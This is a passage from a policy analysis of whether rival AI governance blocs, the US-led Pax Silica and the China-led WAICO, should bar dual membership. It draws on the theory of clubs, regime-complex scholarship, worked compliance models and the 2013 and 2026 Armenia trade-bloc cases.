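Exclusivity also does nothing to stop the bloc's leader from selling to rivals. Bean notes in *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* that the week Pax Silica launched, the US government said it would let Nvidia sell its advanced H200 chips to China. Partners might reasonably ask why they should cut ties with China when Washington keeps its own.

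### Members escape contradictory duties

A state that belongs to two bodies may be unable to keep its promises to both. Suppose one body told its members to keep testing methods secret, and the other told its members to pool them for the benefit of poorer countries. A government in both would have to break one of these promises. It would have a good excuse, and the other members could not easily tell whether it was unable to comply or simply unwilling. An exclusivity rule removes both the conflict and the excuse. It also prevents the government from forum shopping, which means taking a question to whichever body is likely to give the softer answer.

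An exclusivity rule could strengthen commitments even if threats don't work, by sparing members contradictory duties. In the early 1990s Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes, Oran Young and other scholars argued that states keep most of their treaty promises without any threat of punishment. They thought failures usually came from ambiguous terms, a lack of capacity, or social and economic changes that nobody controls, and they recommended consultation, technical and financial help, and more transparency. Contradictory duties could also lead a well-meaning government to break its promises, so removing them would help it comply.

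An exclusivity rule would currently resolve few conflicts between members' duties, because neither bloc tells its members how to test models, and only some of WAICO's joint research would touch technology that Pax Silica members want to protect. The argument for exclusivity would be stronger if both blocs wrote detailed safety rules, although they could also resolve conflicts by agreeing which duty comes first.

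### A small group can agree on stricter rules

The economic theory of clubs begins with James Buchanan's *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965). Buchanan asked how many people should share something like a swimming pool. Each new member reduces what the others have to pay but, beyond some point, makes the pool less pleasant to use. The club is the best size when the saving from one more member equals the loss. This size depends on the good. A pair of shoes suits one person, a pool suits a few dozen families, and a purely public good, which one person can use without leaving less for anyone else, has no upper limit.

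New members bring an AI bloc minerals, money or engineers, but they also add disagreement and raise the risk of a leak, much as new members can crowd a club. A bloc that admits everyone may therefore be too large for its purpose. The analogy is loose, because Buchanan applied his theory of clubs only to people who join for economic reasons, and governments also join blocs for prestige or to please a powerful ally.

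Buchanan's theory explains why a group might stay small, but it does not show that a small group can enforce stricter rules. For that, supporters of exclusivity can turn to *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996), in which George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied to scholars who played down punishment. They accepted that states usually keep their treaties but doubted that this makes enforcement unimportant, since states may be signing treaties that require little of them. They compared this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes because it has switched to easier pieces.

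Downs and colleagues therefore compared treaties by their depth, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. In their model, two states would each charge a 100% tariff without a treaty. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each would gain more in the short run by cheating. If one cheats, the other abandons the treaty for a fixed number of periods. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs a punishment of only two periods to make cheating unprofitable. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and even a permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than 37.19%. The exact figures depend on the assumed payoffs, but the general result is that, as cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty.

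Their evidence from real treaties is suggestive. International limits on oil discharges from tankers at sea had little effect for more than two decades. After 1978, governments required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could see, and ports could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate. A day's detention cost an operator about $20,000, and compliance became almost perfect. In the Mediterranean, by contrast, governments reached a consensus on pollution by removing any meaningful limits on dumping, and pollution increased.

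The Mediterranean case fits the claim that broader membership can make commitments shallower. Downs and colleagues suggested that a group might admit only states that will seldom need to break its rules. Such a group loses whatever the excluded states would have contributed, but its members can set and enforce a higher standard. They offered this as one possible strategy, and wrote "We do not know" about whether states must choose between solving a problem and building a broad community.

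In a later paper, *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), the same three researchers noted that many international organisations start small and expand, even though their founders could have invited nearly everyone at the outset. Their rational-choice explanation is that the keenest states can settle demanding terms before less enthusiastic ones join. This is a good argument for choosing members carefully and admitting them in the right order, but doing so does not require a ban on joining other bodies, and neither did the tanker rules.

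An exclusivity rule could still help if it selected the states that care most about safety, but there is little reason to expect this. According to The Jerusalem Post, the US hopes to starve China of resources by making countries choose. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) describes a coalition that Washington put together for its capabilities, such as Australian minerals, Japanese and South Korean chipmaking, and Gulf capital. Members also disagree about regulation. In January, before the European Union joined, Helberg said that the US and the EU "deeply diverge" on software and AI. Both could easily meet an exclusivity requirement, but they would still have to write safety rules together.

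### A worked example

It is possible to put these arguments into one simple calculation. The example is an original illustration, with numbers that describe no real state.

Suppose a state gains *a* from bloc A and *b* from bloc B. Following A's safety rules costs it *c*, for example because it has to pay for tests and delay useful products. If it breaks the rules, A catches and expels it with probability *p*.

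When the state can belong to both blocs, it receives a + b − c if it complies. If it breaks the rules, it saves *c* but risks losing *a*, so on average it receives a + b − p·a. It therefore complies if:

c ≤ p·a

Under an exclusivity rule, the state gives up *b* to be in A, and receives a − c if it complies. If it breaks the rules and A expels it, it can move to B and collect *b* there. On average it then receives a − p·(a − b), so it complies only if:

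c ≤ p·(a − b)

With *a* = 10, *b* = 4 and *p* = 0.5, the state will accept a cost of up to 5 when it can belong to both blocs, but only 3 under exclusivity. With dual membership, the state keeps *b* even if it is expelled, so expulsion makes it lose all of *a*. Under exclusivity, an expelled state can join the other bloc and gain *b*, so it loses only *a* − *b*. This lowers the threshold by *p*·*b*, which here is 2. Taken alone, then, the exclusivity rule makes the state less willing to follow demanding safety rules.

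Supporters of exclusivity can reply that the rule would change the other numbers too, and each of their four arguments corresponds to one change.

| Change under exclusivity | Argument behind it | Highest cost the state will bear |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3 |
| *a* rises from 10 to 14 | Members share more when secrets are safe | 5 |
| *p* rises from 0.5 to about 0.83 | A small, like-minded group enforces its rules | 5 |
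| B refuses expelled states | A costly choice closes the way back | 5 |
| *c* falls by 2 | Members escape contradictory duties | 3, but a duty that used to cost 5 now costs 3 |

Smaller gains can also add up. If *a* rises to 12 and *p* to 0.625, the threshold returns to 5. If *a* reaches 14 and B also refuses expelled states, the threshold rises to 7, and exclusivity does better than dual membership did. The case for exclusivity is therefore coherent, but it depends on how large these changes would be.

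Raising *a* by 40% would be difficult. Helberg estimated in January that countries in the group held roughly 76% of the world's semiconductor manufacturing capacity, and said talks on preferential access to markets and minerals were under way. But Bean wrote soon after the launch that partners had little confidence that Washington would stay committed. Mines and chip factories often need five to ten years of investment, and the administration had three years left. He suggested firmer offers, such as a 20-year US Defense Department guarantee to buy a partner's minerals. The Atlantic Council reports that members get "concierge" help with buying American AI products, but foreign companies appear ineligible to take part in US export packages. Exclusivity could also lower *a*, because a smaller bloc has fewer suppliers, and the Atlantic Council warns that members still depend on outsiders for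 minerals.

Exclusivity could raise or lower the probability *p*. A small group might watch its members more closely and agree on a punishment more easily. But under exclusivity, an expelled state may join the rival, so the other members would hesitate to expel it, especially if they need its minerals. If that reduced *p* to 0.4, the threshold would fall to 2.4. Downs and colleagues give another reason for doubt, arguing that political leaders tend to keep penalties modest because they expect to want to break the rules themselves when pressure at home is strong enough.

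It would also be hard to persuade B to refuse expelled states. WAICO is open to any state, and Beijing would probably be glad to admit one that had fallen out with Washington. If the two blocs instead agreed to honour each other's expulsions on safety grounds, a state in both would risk losing 14, and its threshold would be 7, compared with 5 under exclusivity. In this example the strongest deterrent is dual membership with cooperation between the blocs, although neither has proposed anything like it.

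The effect of exclusivity also depends on *b*, the benefits that require WAICO membership. These may be small, since Chinese open-weight models are available to everyone. If *b* is 1, the thresholds are 5 and 4.5, so exclusivity does little damage. But a government then gives up very little by choosing a bloc, so its choice is weak evidence of how serious it is. The choice is informative only when *b* is large, which is also when the option of joining the other bloc most weakens the threat of expulsion.

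A supporter could object that the calculation follows one state and ignores how exclusivity changes the bloc's membership. Take a second state, which gains only 3 from A and 4 from B, and suppose that following A's safety rules reduces each state's gain by 2. With dual membership, the second state joins both blocs and breaks A's rules, because 2 exceeds its threshold of 1.5. Under exclusivity, it leaves for B, while the original state stays and complies. Every remaining member of A now keeps the rules, and they may trust each other more, which could raise *a*. But the same number of governments follow the rules as before, and A's record would improve because the state that broke them had left.

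For simplicity, the example also assumes that the state gets no benefit of its own from safer AI and that expulsion is the only punishment. A government that feared accidents at home would consider part of *c* worth spending for its own safety, and would follow stricter rules under either arrangement.

### Is AI safety something a club can supply?

A club works best when it can keep its benefits from outsiders. A bloc can withhold chips, investment and places on joint projects, as well as some safety services, such as expert testing. A team of testers has limited hours, so each additional government that uses it makes the others wait longer. A bloc could reasonably build such a team, require membership to use it and limit the number of users.

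Warnings about accidents are different, because sharing a warning with one more government doesn't leave less for the others. The only risk of a wider audience is that the details help an attacker. Buchanan's reasoning would then imply a small group for the technical details and a very large one for the basic warning that something has gone wrong, but an exclusivity rule limits both to the same group.

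Preventing AI accidents is close to a purely public good. A member that stops an AI agent from spreading through the internet protects outsiders as well as its allies, and members may suffer as much as anyone from an outsider's carelessness. For goods of this kind, Buchanan concluded that even "the all-inclusive club remains too small", because each additional person could benefit and contribute without taking anything away from the others.

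Expulsion also works badly as a remedy here because it punishes a state without removing the danger. A state expelled from an AI bloc can go on running the same unsafe systems, which can still reach the members' networks, and the members may have lost their best chance of hearing about the next accident.

American companies build the strongest models, so better testing within even a small American-led bloc would reduce the danger to everyone, including people in countries that refused to join. Because the bloc could not limit this safety benefit to its members, it could encourage countries to contribute by making access to chips depend on testing. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a similar exchange for climate policy, in which a club of states would cut emissions and charge tariffs on countries that stayed out.

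An exclusivity rule can strengthen commitments only if the bloc makes its benefits depend on safety. Under the draft letter, a government could meet the condition by leaving WAICO without testing or reporting anything, and would fail it by staying in both blocs even if it tested every model.

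## What does the theory of regime complexes say about forbidding overlap?

Governments can address AI through more than a hundred institutions and often belong to several, but the case for exclusivity treats a bloc as if it stood alone. Political scientists call this a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that govern the same issue with none ranked above the others. For two decades they have argued about the effects of states belonging to several of these institutions. Some think overlap lets governments escape their promises, while others have found that states that belong to two institutions push them to become more compatible. An exclusivity rule would weaken both effects, so its value depends partly on which is larger.

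### Where the idea comes from

The theory began in 2004 with *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, in which Raustiala and Victor traced a century of argument over who owns the genes in wild plants and in the varieties bred from them. For most of history nobody owned these genes, and anyone could take a seed or a cutting. Seed companies, and later biotechnology companies, pressed governments for patents on the plants they had improved. Poorer countries with many wild plants then claimed ownership of the raw material.

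Governments negotiated the matter in several forums, including the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the trade talks that created the World Trade Organization (WTO) and a UN convention on biodiversity. The agreements partly overlapped, and none had priority over the rest.

Raustiala and Victor expected four things of a regime complex. Negotiators would build on rules already in force elsewhere. Governments would seek out the forum that suited them best. Agreements would contradict each other because different officials negotiated them on different timetables. Governments would then write vague rules to hide the contradictions, and would work out the details in practice. The history of seeds fits all four, although it is a single case and Raustiala and Victor did not claim a full theory.

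Keohane and Victor (2010), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, describe a spectrum from a single comprehensive, hierarchical regime to a scatter of unconnected bodies, with regime complexes in between. States create a single regime when nearly all the most powerful ones want similar things across the whole issue. AI doesn't meet that condition, because the two most powerful states each lead a bloc.

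Keohane and Victor thought a regime complex could be more flexible and adaptable than any comprehensive treaty that governments would accept, which is useful when nobody knows how a problem will develop. But overlap isn't good in itself, and they wanted a complex to meet standards such as coherence, clear rules, accountability and sound knowledge. They judged that climate arrangements fell short. In lecture slides also titled *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2010), Keohane said that an optimal comprehensive regime would be better and that governments should "make the best of a bad situation".

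Given their vague safety texts, the two AI blocs would do badly on these standards with or without dual members.

### How overlap can weaken rules

Forum shopping strongly influenced the rules on seeds. Developing countries dominated the FAO, where in 1983 governments adopted a text that treated all plant genetic resources, including varieties bred by companies, as the common heritage of mankind. The United States took its demand for patents to the trade talks, where it could link patents to market access. Developing countries in turn used the biodiversity talks to seek what they could not get in the trade talks.

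Marc Busch, a political scientist who studied trade disputes over Mexican brooms and Canadian periodicals, argued in 2007 that governments choosing where to file a complaint consider where a ruling would give them the most useful precedent, as well as where they can win. A government deciding where to complain about a foreign AI model might likewise consider how the decision would affect its own developers.

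Governments differ in their ability to forum-shop. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, reviewed the history of international bodies for lessons about AI and noted that the United States led most of the successful attempts at forum shopping. Developed countries moved intellectual property from one UN body to another and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. An exclusivity rule would restrict third states, which are mostly weak forum shoppers, and leave a leading power free to found a new body or move an issue elsewhere.

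Third states could still shop among blocs. A government that may join only one has to make a single choice that covers every issue. It might choose a bloc for its chips or its training courses and accept whatever safety rules came with them. The bloc leaders, who want the country's minerals or its political support, would then have a reason to keep the safety rules light.

Contradictory rules are a second problem, and some governments create them on purpose. Raustiala and Victor call this "strategic inconsistency". For example, developing countries put language into the biodiversity convention that could rank patents below environmental and development goals, which helped to reopen the debate over how to rank them.

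Governments then held further talks about the contradictions. International gene banks at first ignored the new ownership rules or tried to separate samples collected before 1992 from those collected after. But separation was expensive, and modern crop varieties descend from dozens of strains. After a decade of experiment and argument, governments adopted a treaty in 2002 that created a shared pool for 35 food crops and 29 feed crops. Companies that sell products developed from the pool must pay part of their profits into a conservation fund.

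An exclusivity rule would spare each member from obeying two contradictory rules, but the blocs' rules could still contradict each other. Governments repaired the seed rules because the contradictions caused them trouble. If no state belonged to both AI blocs, the contradictions would mainly affect companies and users that operate in both, and governments would have less reason to fix them.

Karen Alter and Sophie Meunier pointed out in 2009 that overlap can also blur responsibility, because outsiders find it harder to tell who is to blame for a failure when several bodies cover an issue. Suppose a company in a state that belonged to both blocs released an AI agent that damaged a foreign power grid. Officials in each bloc could assume that the other was dealing with it. Exclusivity would help here, because each government would answer to one group. It would help less if the damage crossed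 from one bloc to the other, since the two governments would have no bloc in common. Alter and Meunier also saw an advantage in overlap, since the same small circle of diplomats meets repeatedly and may learn to work together.

Finally, a coalition may found a rival to an existing body because it dislikes that body's rules and either cannot change them from inside or was never a member. The rival's rules conflict with the old ones, and the coalition tries to draw activity to the new body. Julia Morse and Robert Keohane called this "competitive regime creation" in 2014. Germany and its partners, for example, campaigned for the International Renewable Energy Agency, founded in 2009, because they thought the older International Energy Agency neglected renewables. Guey and colleagues see WAICO partly as such a challenge to Western-led clubs, though they think its design best fits a body that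 helps developing countries agree on common positions.

An exclusivity rule comes too late to prevent WAICO's creation, but it could slow its growth by making governments give up a seat in the other bloc to join. It could also deepen the division between the blocs. A government with seats in both can complain in one while threatening to put its effort into the other. If it has to give up a seat, the bloc it leaves loses a critic who might have improved it, and the other keeps a member with fewer alternatives.

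### How shared members can make bodies fit together

Thomas Gehring and Benjamin Faude explained in 2014 how order can emerge among overlapping bodies with nobody in charge. When two bodies begin to regulate the same activity and their rules clash, states that belong to both bear much of the burden, because they have to reconcile the rules at home and pay for duplicate work. These states also have a say in both bodies, so they can press each one to specialise. If enough members do this, the bodies settle into a division of labour. For trade in genetically modified crops, Gehring and Faude found that the WTO, the FAO and the World Health Organization had come to perform different tasks.

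An exclusivity rule would remove the shared members that apply this pressure, making the blocs more likely to duplicate each other's work. The immediate loss would be small, because Kazakhstan, the only known dual member, could hardly push Washington and Beijing into a division of labour. The greater loss would be the shared members that the blocs might otherwise have gained over the next decade.

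Tyler Pratt studied another way of avoiding clashes, in which the members of one organisation accept rules written in another. In 2018 he reported how often this deference appeared in more than 2,000 policy documents on counterterrorism, intellectual property and election monitoring. He found that organisations that deferred to one another were more likely to concentrate on separate tasks, and that organisations with weaker members tended to defer to those with stronger ones.

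Deference doesn't require shared members. WAICO's Council could adopt a testing method from an American-led group even if no state belonged to both. But somebody has to know the method and propose it, and governments find it easier to accept rules they helped write. In 2005 the UN Security Council urged all states to follow the standards on terrorist financing set by the Financial Action Task Force, a much smaller body. Four of the Security Council's five permanent members already belonged to the Task Force, and China joined two years later.

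Stephanie Hofmann's work on NATO and the European Union shows that a state's options depend on which organisations it belongs to. Most EU countries also belong to NATO, and both organisations run military missions. A state in both can act as a broker, because it knows what each is planning and can suggest arrangements that suit both. It can also forum-shop. A state in only one can take cooperation hostage, blocking it until it gets its way on something else. Turkey belongs to NATO but not to the EU, and Cyprus belongs to the EU but not to NATO. Because of their long dispute over the island, each has obstructed formal cooperation between the two organisations.

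An exclusivity rule would end brokering by dual members but not necessarily hostage-taking. Turkey and Cyprus each belong to only one of the organisations, and the rule would put every state in that position. If a bloc decided by consensus, one hostile member could veto contact with the other bloc, and there would be no dual members to argue for contact.

The seed case suggests that shared members may not be enough to align two institutions' rules. The WTO and the biodiversity convention had broadly the same members, but their rules still diverged. Governments sent trade and finance ministers to one and environment ministers to the other, and the two groups wanted different things. A country that belongs to both AI blocs could behave the same way if its trade ministry dealt with Washington and its science ministry with Shanghai. Small governments may make better brokers, since the same few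 officials often handle everything.

How many brokers would be enough? A simple calculation gives a feel for the answer, though its numbers are an original illustration and describe no real states. Suppose *n* states belong to both blocs, and each independently passes on a useful piece of safety information with probability *q*. The chance that the information crosses is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The same states might leak a secret, each with probability *r*, so the chance of a leak is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. With *q* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.05, the results are:

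| Shared members | Useful information crosses | A secret leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 30% | 5% |
| 3 | 66% | 14% |
| 10 | 97% | 40% |

The first few members that belong to both blocs bring most of the benefit, while later ones mostly add risk. A bloc that feared leaks might therefore do better to accept a few dual members, or to share less with them, than to ban them all. A ban would make sense if dual members were about as likely to leak secrets as to pass on useful information, or if a single leak would be disastrous. The calculation also assumes that information can pass between the blocs only through dual members, so it overstates the harm a ban would do.

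### Where the predictions conflict

Scholars on both sides could agree that an exclusivity rule would stop members from playing one bloc off against the other issue by issue. They would disagree about its effects on the rules and on states' behaviour.

| What to observe | If forum shopping matters more | If shared members matter more |
|---|---|---|
| Safety record of states in two rival bodies | Worse than that of similar states in one | About the same, or better |
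| Rules of two bodies with many shared members | Stay contradictory | Become compatible |
| Effect of a ban on dual membership | Members keep more of their promises | Contradictions last longer and work is duplicated |

The most useful evidence would come from following many pairs of bodies with similar tasks over several years. If pairs with more shared members contradict each other less over time, the shared members are probably helping. States that join two bodies may differ from those that join one, so a fair comparison would also need to track each state before and after it gained or lost a second membership.

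The AI blocs cannot yet provide this evidence, because they have only one known dual member and hardly any safety duties for a forum shopper to escape or a broker to reconcile. The fisheries bodies are a better place to look, since many of them share members.

Researchers could still start collecting data on AI governance now, which would give them a baseline for judging an exclusivity rule. Cihon and colleagues proposed tracking whether different bodies' rules conflict, whether officials coordinate their work, and whether anyone is filling gaps in coverage. They suggested surveying experts, mapping the links between institutions, and using software to find contradictions between texts.

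### What studies of AI institutions have found

Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that AI governance fits the description of a regime complex, because it has many partly overlapping arrangements and no central institution. They drew on a Council of Europe inventory that recorded 166 AI initiatives by international organisations between 2015 and 2021, compared with 154 by national authorities. They listed forum shopping and legal inconsistency as subjects for future research, so in 2023 these were still more expectations about AI than findings.

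Tallberg and colleagues also noted that a few well-resourced producers make AI systems while many weaker actors use them. An exclusivity rule would mainly sort the users into blocs and would not directly affect how American and Chinese developers build their models.

Two years later Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg coded more than a hundred AI governance institutions. According to Guey and colleagues' summary, the institutions have no hierarchy, cluster in Europe and differ only weakly in what they do. This supports the worry about forum shopping, because a government can easily swap one body for another when the two do similar jobs. It also suggests that the division of labour described by Gehring and Faude has not yet emerged. But the field is young, and Geith (2026) still describes its arrangements in *The AI governance regime complex* as nascent and only partly overlapping.

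Because there are so many AI institutions, a ban on belonging to both Pax Silica and WAICO would leave the two sides many other places to meet. Guey and colleagues expected WAICO to share few members with the Global Partnership on AI, a Western-led body, but they share at least one, Serbia, which hosted the Partnership's ministerial meeting in Belgrade in December 2024 and has since signed the WAICO agreement. Serbia can carry ideas between Western-led and Chinese-led bodies without belonging to Pax Silica. The damage from an exclusivity rule would therefore depend on how broad it was. Brokers like Serbia could continue if Washington applied the draft letter's phrase "duplicative initiatives" to WAICO alone, but few would remain if both powers began to police membership of every AI body.

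Cihon and colleagues thought a single global body could discourage forum shopping and save poorer countries the cost of attending many meetings. But it could take years to set up, a serious drawback when the technology changes so quickly, and a badly designed one might be worse than having many. Strict rules might also keep the most powerful states out. The researchers advised watching for now whether the existing bodies organise themselves.

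Two exclusive blocs would combine some drawbacks of both arrangements. Each state would depend heavily on one body, as it would under a central institution, but the world would still have two sets of rules. The main benefit would go to small governments, which could concentrate their few AI specialists on one bloc.

Most analysts prefer to keep several institutions. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) forecast that the world would have several. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* goes further, calling consolidation premature and the present decentralised efforts beneficial. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) consider the existing regime complex weak, and they blame competition between states, dysfunctional institutions and disagreement over priorities. They recommend more coordination between existing bodies.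 A ban on dual membership would make that coordination harder.

### Do the two blocs belong to the same regime complex?

All these predictions assume that Pax Silica and WAICO are parts of one system. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) gives a reason to doubt this. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across many kinds of task.) In Max's account, commercial AI has a true regime complex, in which regulators, standards bodies and companies deal with each other regularly. The military and intelligence AI that states develop for security has only opposed security architectures, such as NATO and China's military programmes, with no shared norms, openness or means of verification.

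If the two blocs were opposed security architectures, they would have little useful overlap to lose, and an exclusivity rule would only confirm an existing division. We can test whether they are opposed in this way by checking them against the definition of the term and by looking at what they do.

Raustiala and Victor define a regime complex as a set of institutions that partly overlap on an issue and have no hierarchy. The institutions need not share aims, and the governments in the seed case did not. Pax Silica and WAICO probably qualify, since both promote AI adoption and technological cooperation. Cihon and colleagues' stricter definition requires at least three regimes with overlapping membership. Two blocs with no common members could not meet it by themselves, but they could as part of a wider set that included the UN. If governments extended exclusivity to every AI body, they would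 split one regime complex into two separate systems.

The blocs' activities also fit Max's description poorly. WAICO's programmes and the June statement on AI opportunity both fall on the commercial side of Max's line. The San Francisco Declaration is closer to a security architecture, but it covers only ten governments.

In Max's framework, leaders can turn ordinary commerce into a security issue by treating it as a threat to national security. Max argues that this generally takes a deliberate decision, such as sanctions or export controls. Telling all 35 signatories to choose a bloc would be another such decision, and it could help create the division that its supporters cite as the reason for it.

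Max expects a long period of "fragmented coexistence", in which rivals keep cooperating on commercial AI while competing over military AI. The evidence is a 2020 study of relations between the European Union and Russia, which found that trade and energy links had survived years of crisis. That evidence is now weaker, because after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU banned most imports of Russian oil and sharply reduced its purchases of gas. Such coexistence can evidently last for years, but political leaders can also end it quickly.

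Security rivals have shared a regime. The United States and the Soviet Union led opposed military alliances, yet both joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, as did many of their allies.

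## What happened when trade blocs made states choose?

Trade blocs existed long before anyone proposed an AI bloc, so trade has a much fuller record of states that had to choose. Sometimes the choice was unavoidable because two blocs' rules contradicted each other, and sometimes a powerful member demanded it for its own reasons. The State Department's draft letter looks more like a demand, since the two AI blocs' duties hardly conflict.

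### Why a customs union forces a choice

Members of a free-trade agreement remove tariffs on one another's goods, but each keeps its own tariffs on everyone else's. Members of a customs union go further and all charge outsiders the same tariff.

Suppose a customs union charges a 10% tariff on imported cars, and one member signs a free-trade agreement with a car-making country outside the union. The union's treaty would require that member to charge 10% on the country's cars, while the free-trade agreement would require it to charge nothing. If it charged nothing, importers could avoid the common tariff by bringing cars in through that member and sending them on to the rest of the union without customs checks. Members of a free-trade agreement prevent this by checking at their own borders where each car was made. The checks add paperwork, but they let a country belong to many such agreements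 at once. Serbia, for instance, has had free-trade deals with both the EU and the Russian-led Eurasian Economic Union (EAEU).

Customs unions can allow some exceptions to their common tariff. After joining the World Trade Organization in 2015, Kazakhstan kept lower tariffs than its EAEU partners on some 3,000 product lines and promised to stop those goods from moving on to Russia. But a member could not exempt nearly all its trade, as a full free-trade agreement with an outsider would require.

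An AI bloc would resemble a customs union if its members had to treat outsiders identically, for example by enforcing one list of export controls on chips and models. Following that list would prevent a member from doing joint research with a rival on anything it covered. Pax Silica has not gone that far, and WAICO has no common policy towards outsiders at all. Both are closer to free-trade agreements, but they are looser because neither gives its members a legal right to anything as definite as a tariff cut.

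Safety duties would overlap even more easily. A developer can run two sets of tests on one model, at some extra cost, and a government can report the same accident to two bodies. The duties would be incompatible only if one body required disclosure of information that the other required to be kept secret.

### Armenia and Ukraine in 2013

In July 2013 the EU and Armenia finished negotiating an association agreement, a broad political and economic treaty that included a free-trade area. The EU's foreign policy chief, Catherine Ashton, and its enlargement commissioner, Štefan Füle, said they looked forward to initialling it at a summit in Vilnius that November (Public Radio of Armenia). But on 3 September President Serzh Sargsyan met Vladimir Putin near Moscow and announced that Armenia would join the customs union of Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan, the forerunner of the EAEU (Ananicz, *Armenia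 turns away from the EU*, 2013).

Füle's spokesman had already warned that Customs Union membership would be incompatible with the free-trade part of the EU deal, according to Azatutyun, the Armenian service of the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. Füle told the European Parliament that the obstacle was legal, not ideological, because Armenia could not lower its tariffs for one agreement while raising them for the other, according to *Fule says Customs Union incompatible with AA/DCFTA* (2013).

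Sargsyan then tried to keep the rest of the deal, saying on 2 October that he was ready to sign the association agreement without its free-trade part (Agence Europe, *Signing association agreement without free trade area*, 2013). Füle had already ruled this out in Yerevan, calling the political and trade sections "two parts of one treaty", according to RFE/RL. Armenia initialled no agreement in Vilnius.

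Ukraine had initialled its own association agreement in 2012 and planned to sign it at the same summit. In August 2013 Russian customs officers held up Ukrainian goods at the border for several days. On 21 November the Ukrainian government suspended preparations to sign, and President Viktor Yanukovych went to Vilnius but did not sign. Large protests began in Kyiv. In December Putin offered to lend Ukraine $15 billion and to cut its gas price by about a third.

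Yanukovych fled in February 2014, after about a hundred protesters had died, and Russian forces then seized Crimea. The new Ukrainian government signed the political chapters of the EU agreement in March and the trade chapters in June. By then, Russia was backing an armed revolt in the east.

### Separating exclusivity from Russian pressure

Incompatibility between the blocs does not explain all of this, because Ukraine was not in the customs union. It traded with Russia under a free-trade agreement that former Soviet states had signed in 2011, which was compatible with the EU's. The Russian government argued that European goods would enter Russia duty-free through Ukraine. This was a reasonable worry, though checks on where goods were made are the usual remedy. When the EU deal took effect in January 2016, Russia suspended free trade with Ukraine. Kazakhstan and Belarus had the same agreement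 with Ukraine and the same external tariff as Russia, but they did not follow. This suggests that Russia's suspension was a political choice, because a legal necessity would have applied to all three.

Russia also pressured other states. It banned Moldovan wine on 11 September 2013, although Moldova was not in the customs union either. Füle spoke of threats to withdraw security guarantees or end military cooperation, according to *Fuele deplores Russian pressure on EU's eastern neighbors*.

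Security probably decided the matter for Armenia. It depended on Russia for protection in its conflict with Azerbaijan, and earlier that summer Russia had begun delivering about $1 billion of weapons to Azerbaijan. Sargsyan argued that Armenia could not belong to Russia's military alliance without joining its economic project. The Armenian government denied that it had acted under pressure, but Armenian officials told Irish ministers that security was one of the reasons, according to Ireland's parliament (Oireachtas, 2014).

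Without Russian pressure, Armenia would very likely have initialled the agreement it had just finished negotiating with the EU. Because membership was exclusive, Armenia lost the whole trade deal when it switched to the Russian-led customs union. Exclusivity also gave Russia an efficient way to apply pressure, because one president's decision was enough to end years of negotiation.

The tariff conflict affected only the trade part of the agreement, but Armenia lost the political part too because the EU had chosen to treat the two as inseparable. The EU relaxed this position within months, when it let Ukraine sign the two parts at different times. In November 2017, Armenia signed a new agreement with the EU that kept much of the political and regulatory cooperation and left out the tariff cuts, roughly what Sargsyan had proposed four years earlier. An AI bloc that bundled safety cooperation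 with technology and trade could make the same mistake and lose a safety partner over a dispute about minerals.

### Armenia in 2026

Armenia now faces a stronger form of the conflict it faced in 2013. Its parliament passed a law in 2025 to start the process of joining the EU, though the government has not formally applied. Full membership would mean joining the EU's customs union.

Russia again reacted before any legal conflict existed. Russian authorities blocked many Armenian plant products from 12 June, five days after Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan's party won an election, and then restricted fish and dairy products (Avdaliani, 2026, *Russia's Armenia Strategy*). Armenia's agricultural exports in July were 15.2% lower than a year before. In October the other four members of the EAEU submitted a report on what would happen if they suspended the union's treaty for Armenia. They projected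 that the economy would shrink by 15.6% and that inflation would be 14.9 percentage points higher than otherwise. These governments want Armenia to choose, so the projections are partly a warning and may be too high.

The Eurasian Economic Union has no clear procedure for expelling a member. Avdaliani argues that improvising one would damage the union's reputation and unsettle other members with diversified foreign relations. Meanwhile, Armenia's economy minister, Gevorg Papoyan, asked the union to classify the Russian bans as illegal barriers, which under its rules would oblige Russia to lift them within 30 days, according to The Moscow Times' *Armenia Appeals to Eurasian Economic Union for Removal of Russian Trade Restrictions* (2026).

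The EU responded to the bans with €34 million in support and, from 10 October, two years of lower tariffs on nearly 80% of Armenia's exports to it. Armenia's total exports to the EU had risen by 51% in the first nine months of 2026, to $717 million, according to *Armenia's exports to EU jump 51% to $717 million* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026). The tariff cuts came too late to explain the rise. Exporters who had lost the Russian market may have been looking for another, which would fit Avdaliani's view that Russian pressure gives Armenians a stronger reason to build ties elsewhere.

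In early December Putin told Pashinyan that Armenia could not belong to both the EU and the Eurasian Economic Union (EAEU) (Euronews, *Pashinyan and Putin seek common ground at meeting in Moscow*, 2026). Putin's spokesman said that Armenia would choose during 2027, and Pashinyan mentioned a possible referendum on EAEU membership (ARKA, *Pashinyan informs Putin of Armenia's intention to choose*, 2026).

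Kazakhstan has also pressed Armenia to choose. At a summit in Astana on 29 May, its leader joined those of Russia, Belarus and Kyrgyzstan in a statement that Armenia should hold a referendum on which union it wants, according to Gondola's *Putyin* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Within two months Kazakhstan had joined both AI blocs. The two positions are consistent if the Kazakh government thinks that states have to choose between customs unions but not between AI groups, as the difference between the unions' tariffs and the AI groups' training courses suggests.

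### Exclusivity clauses in American trade agreements

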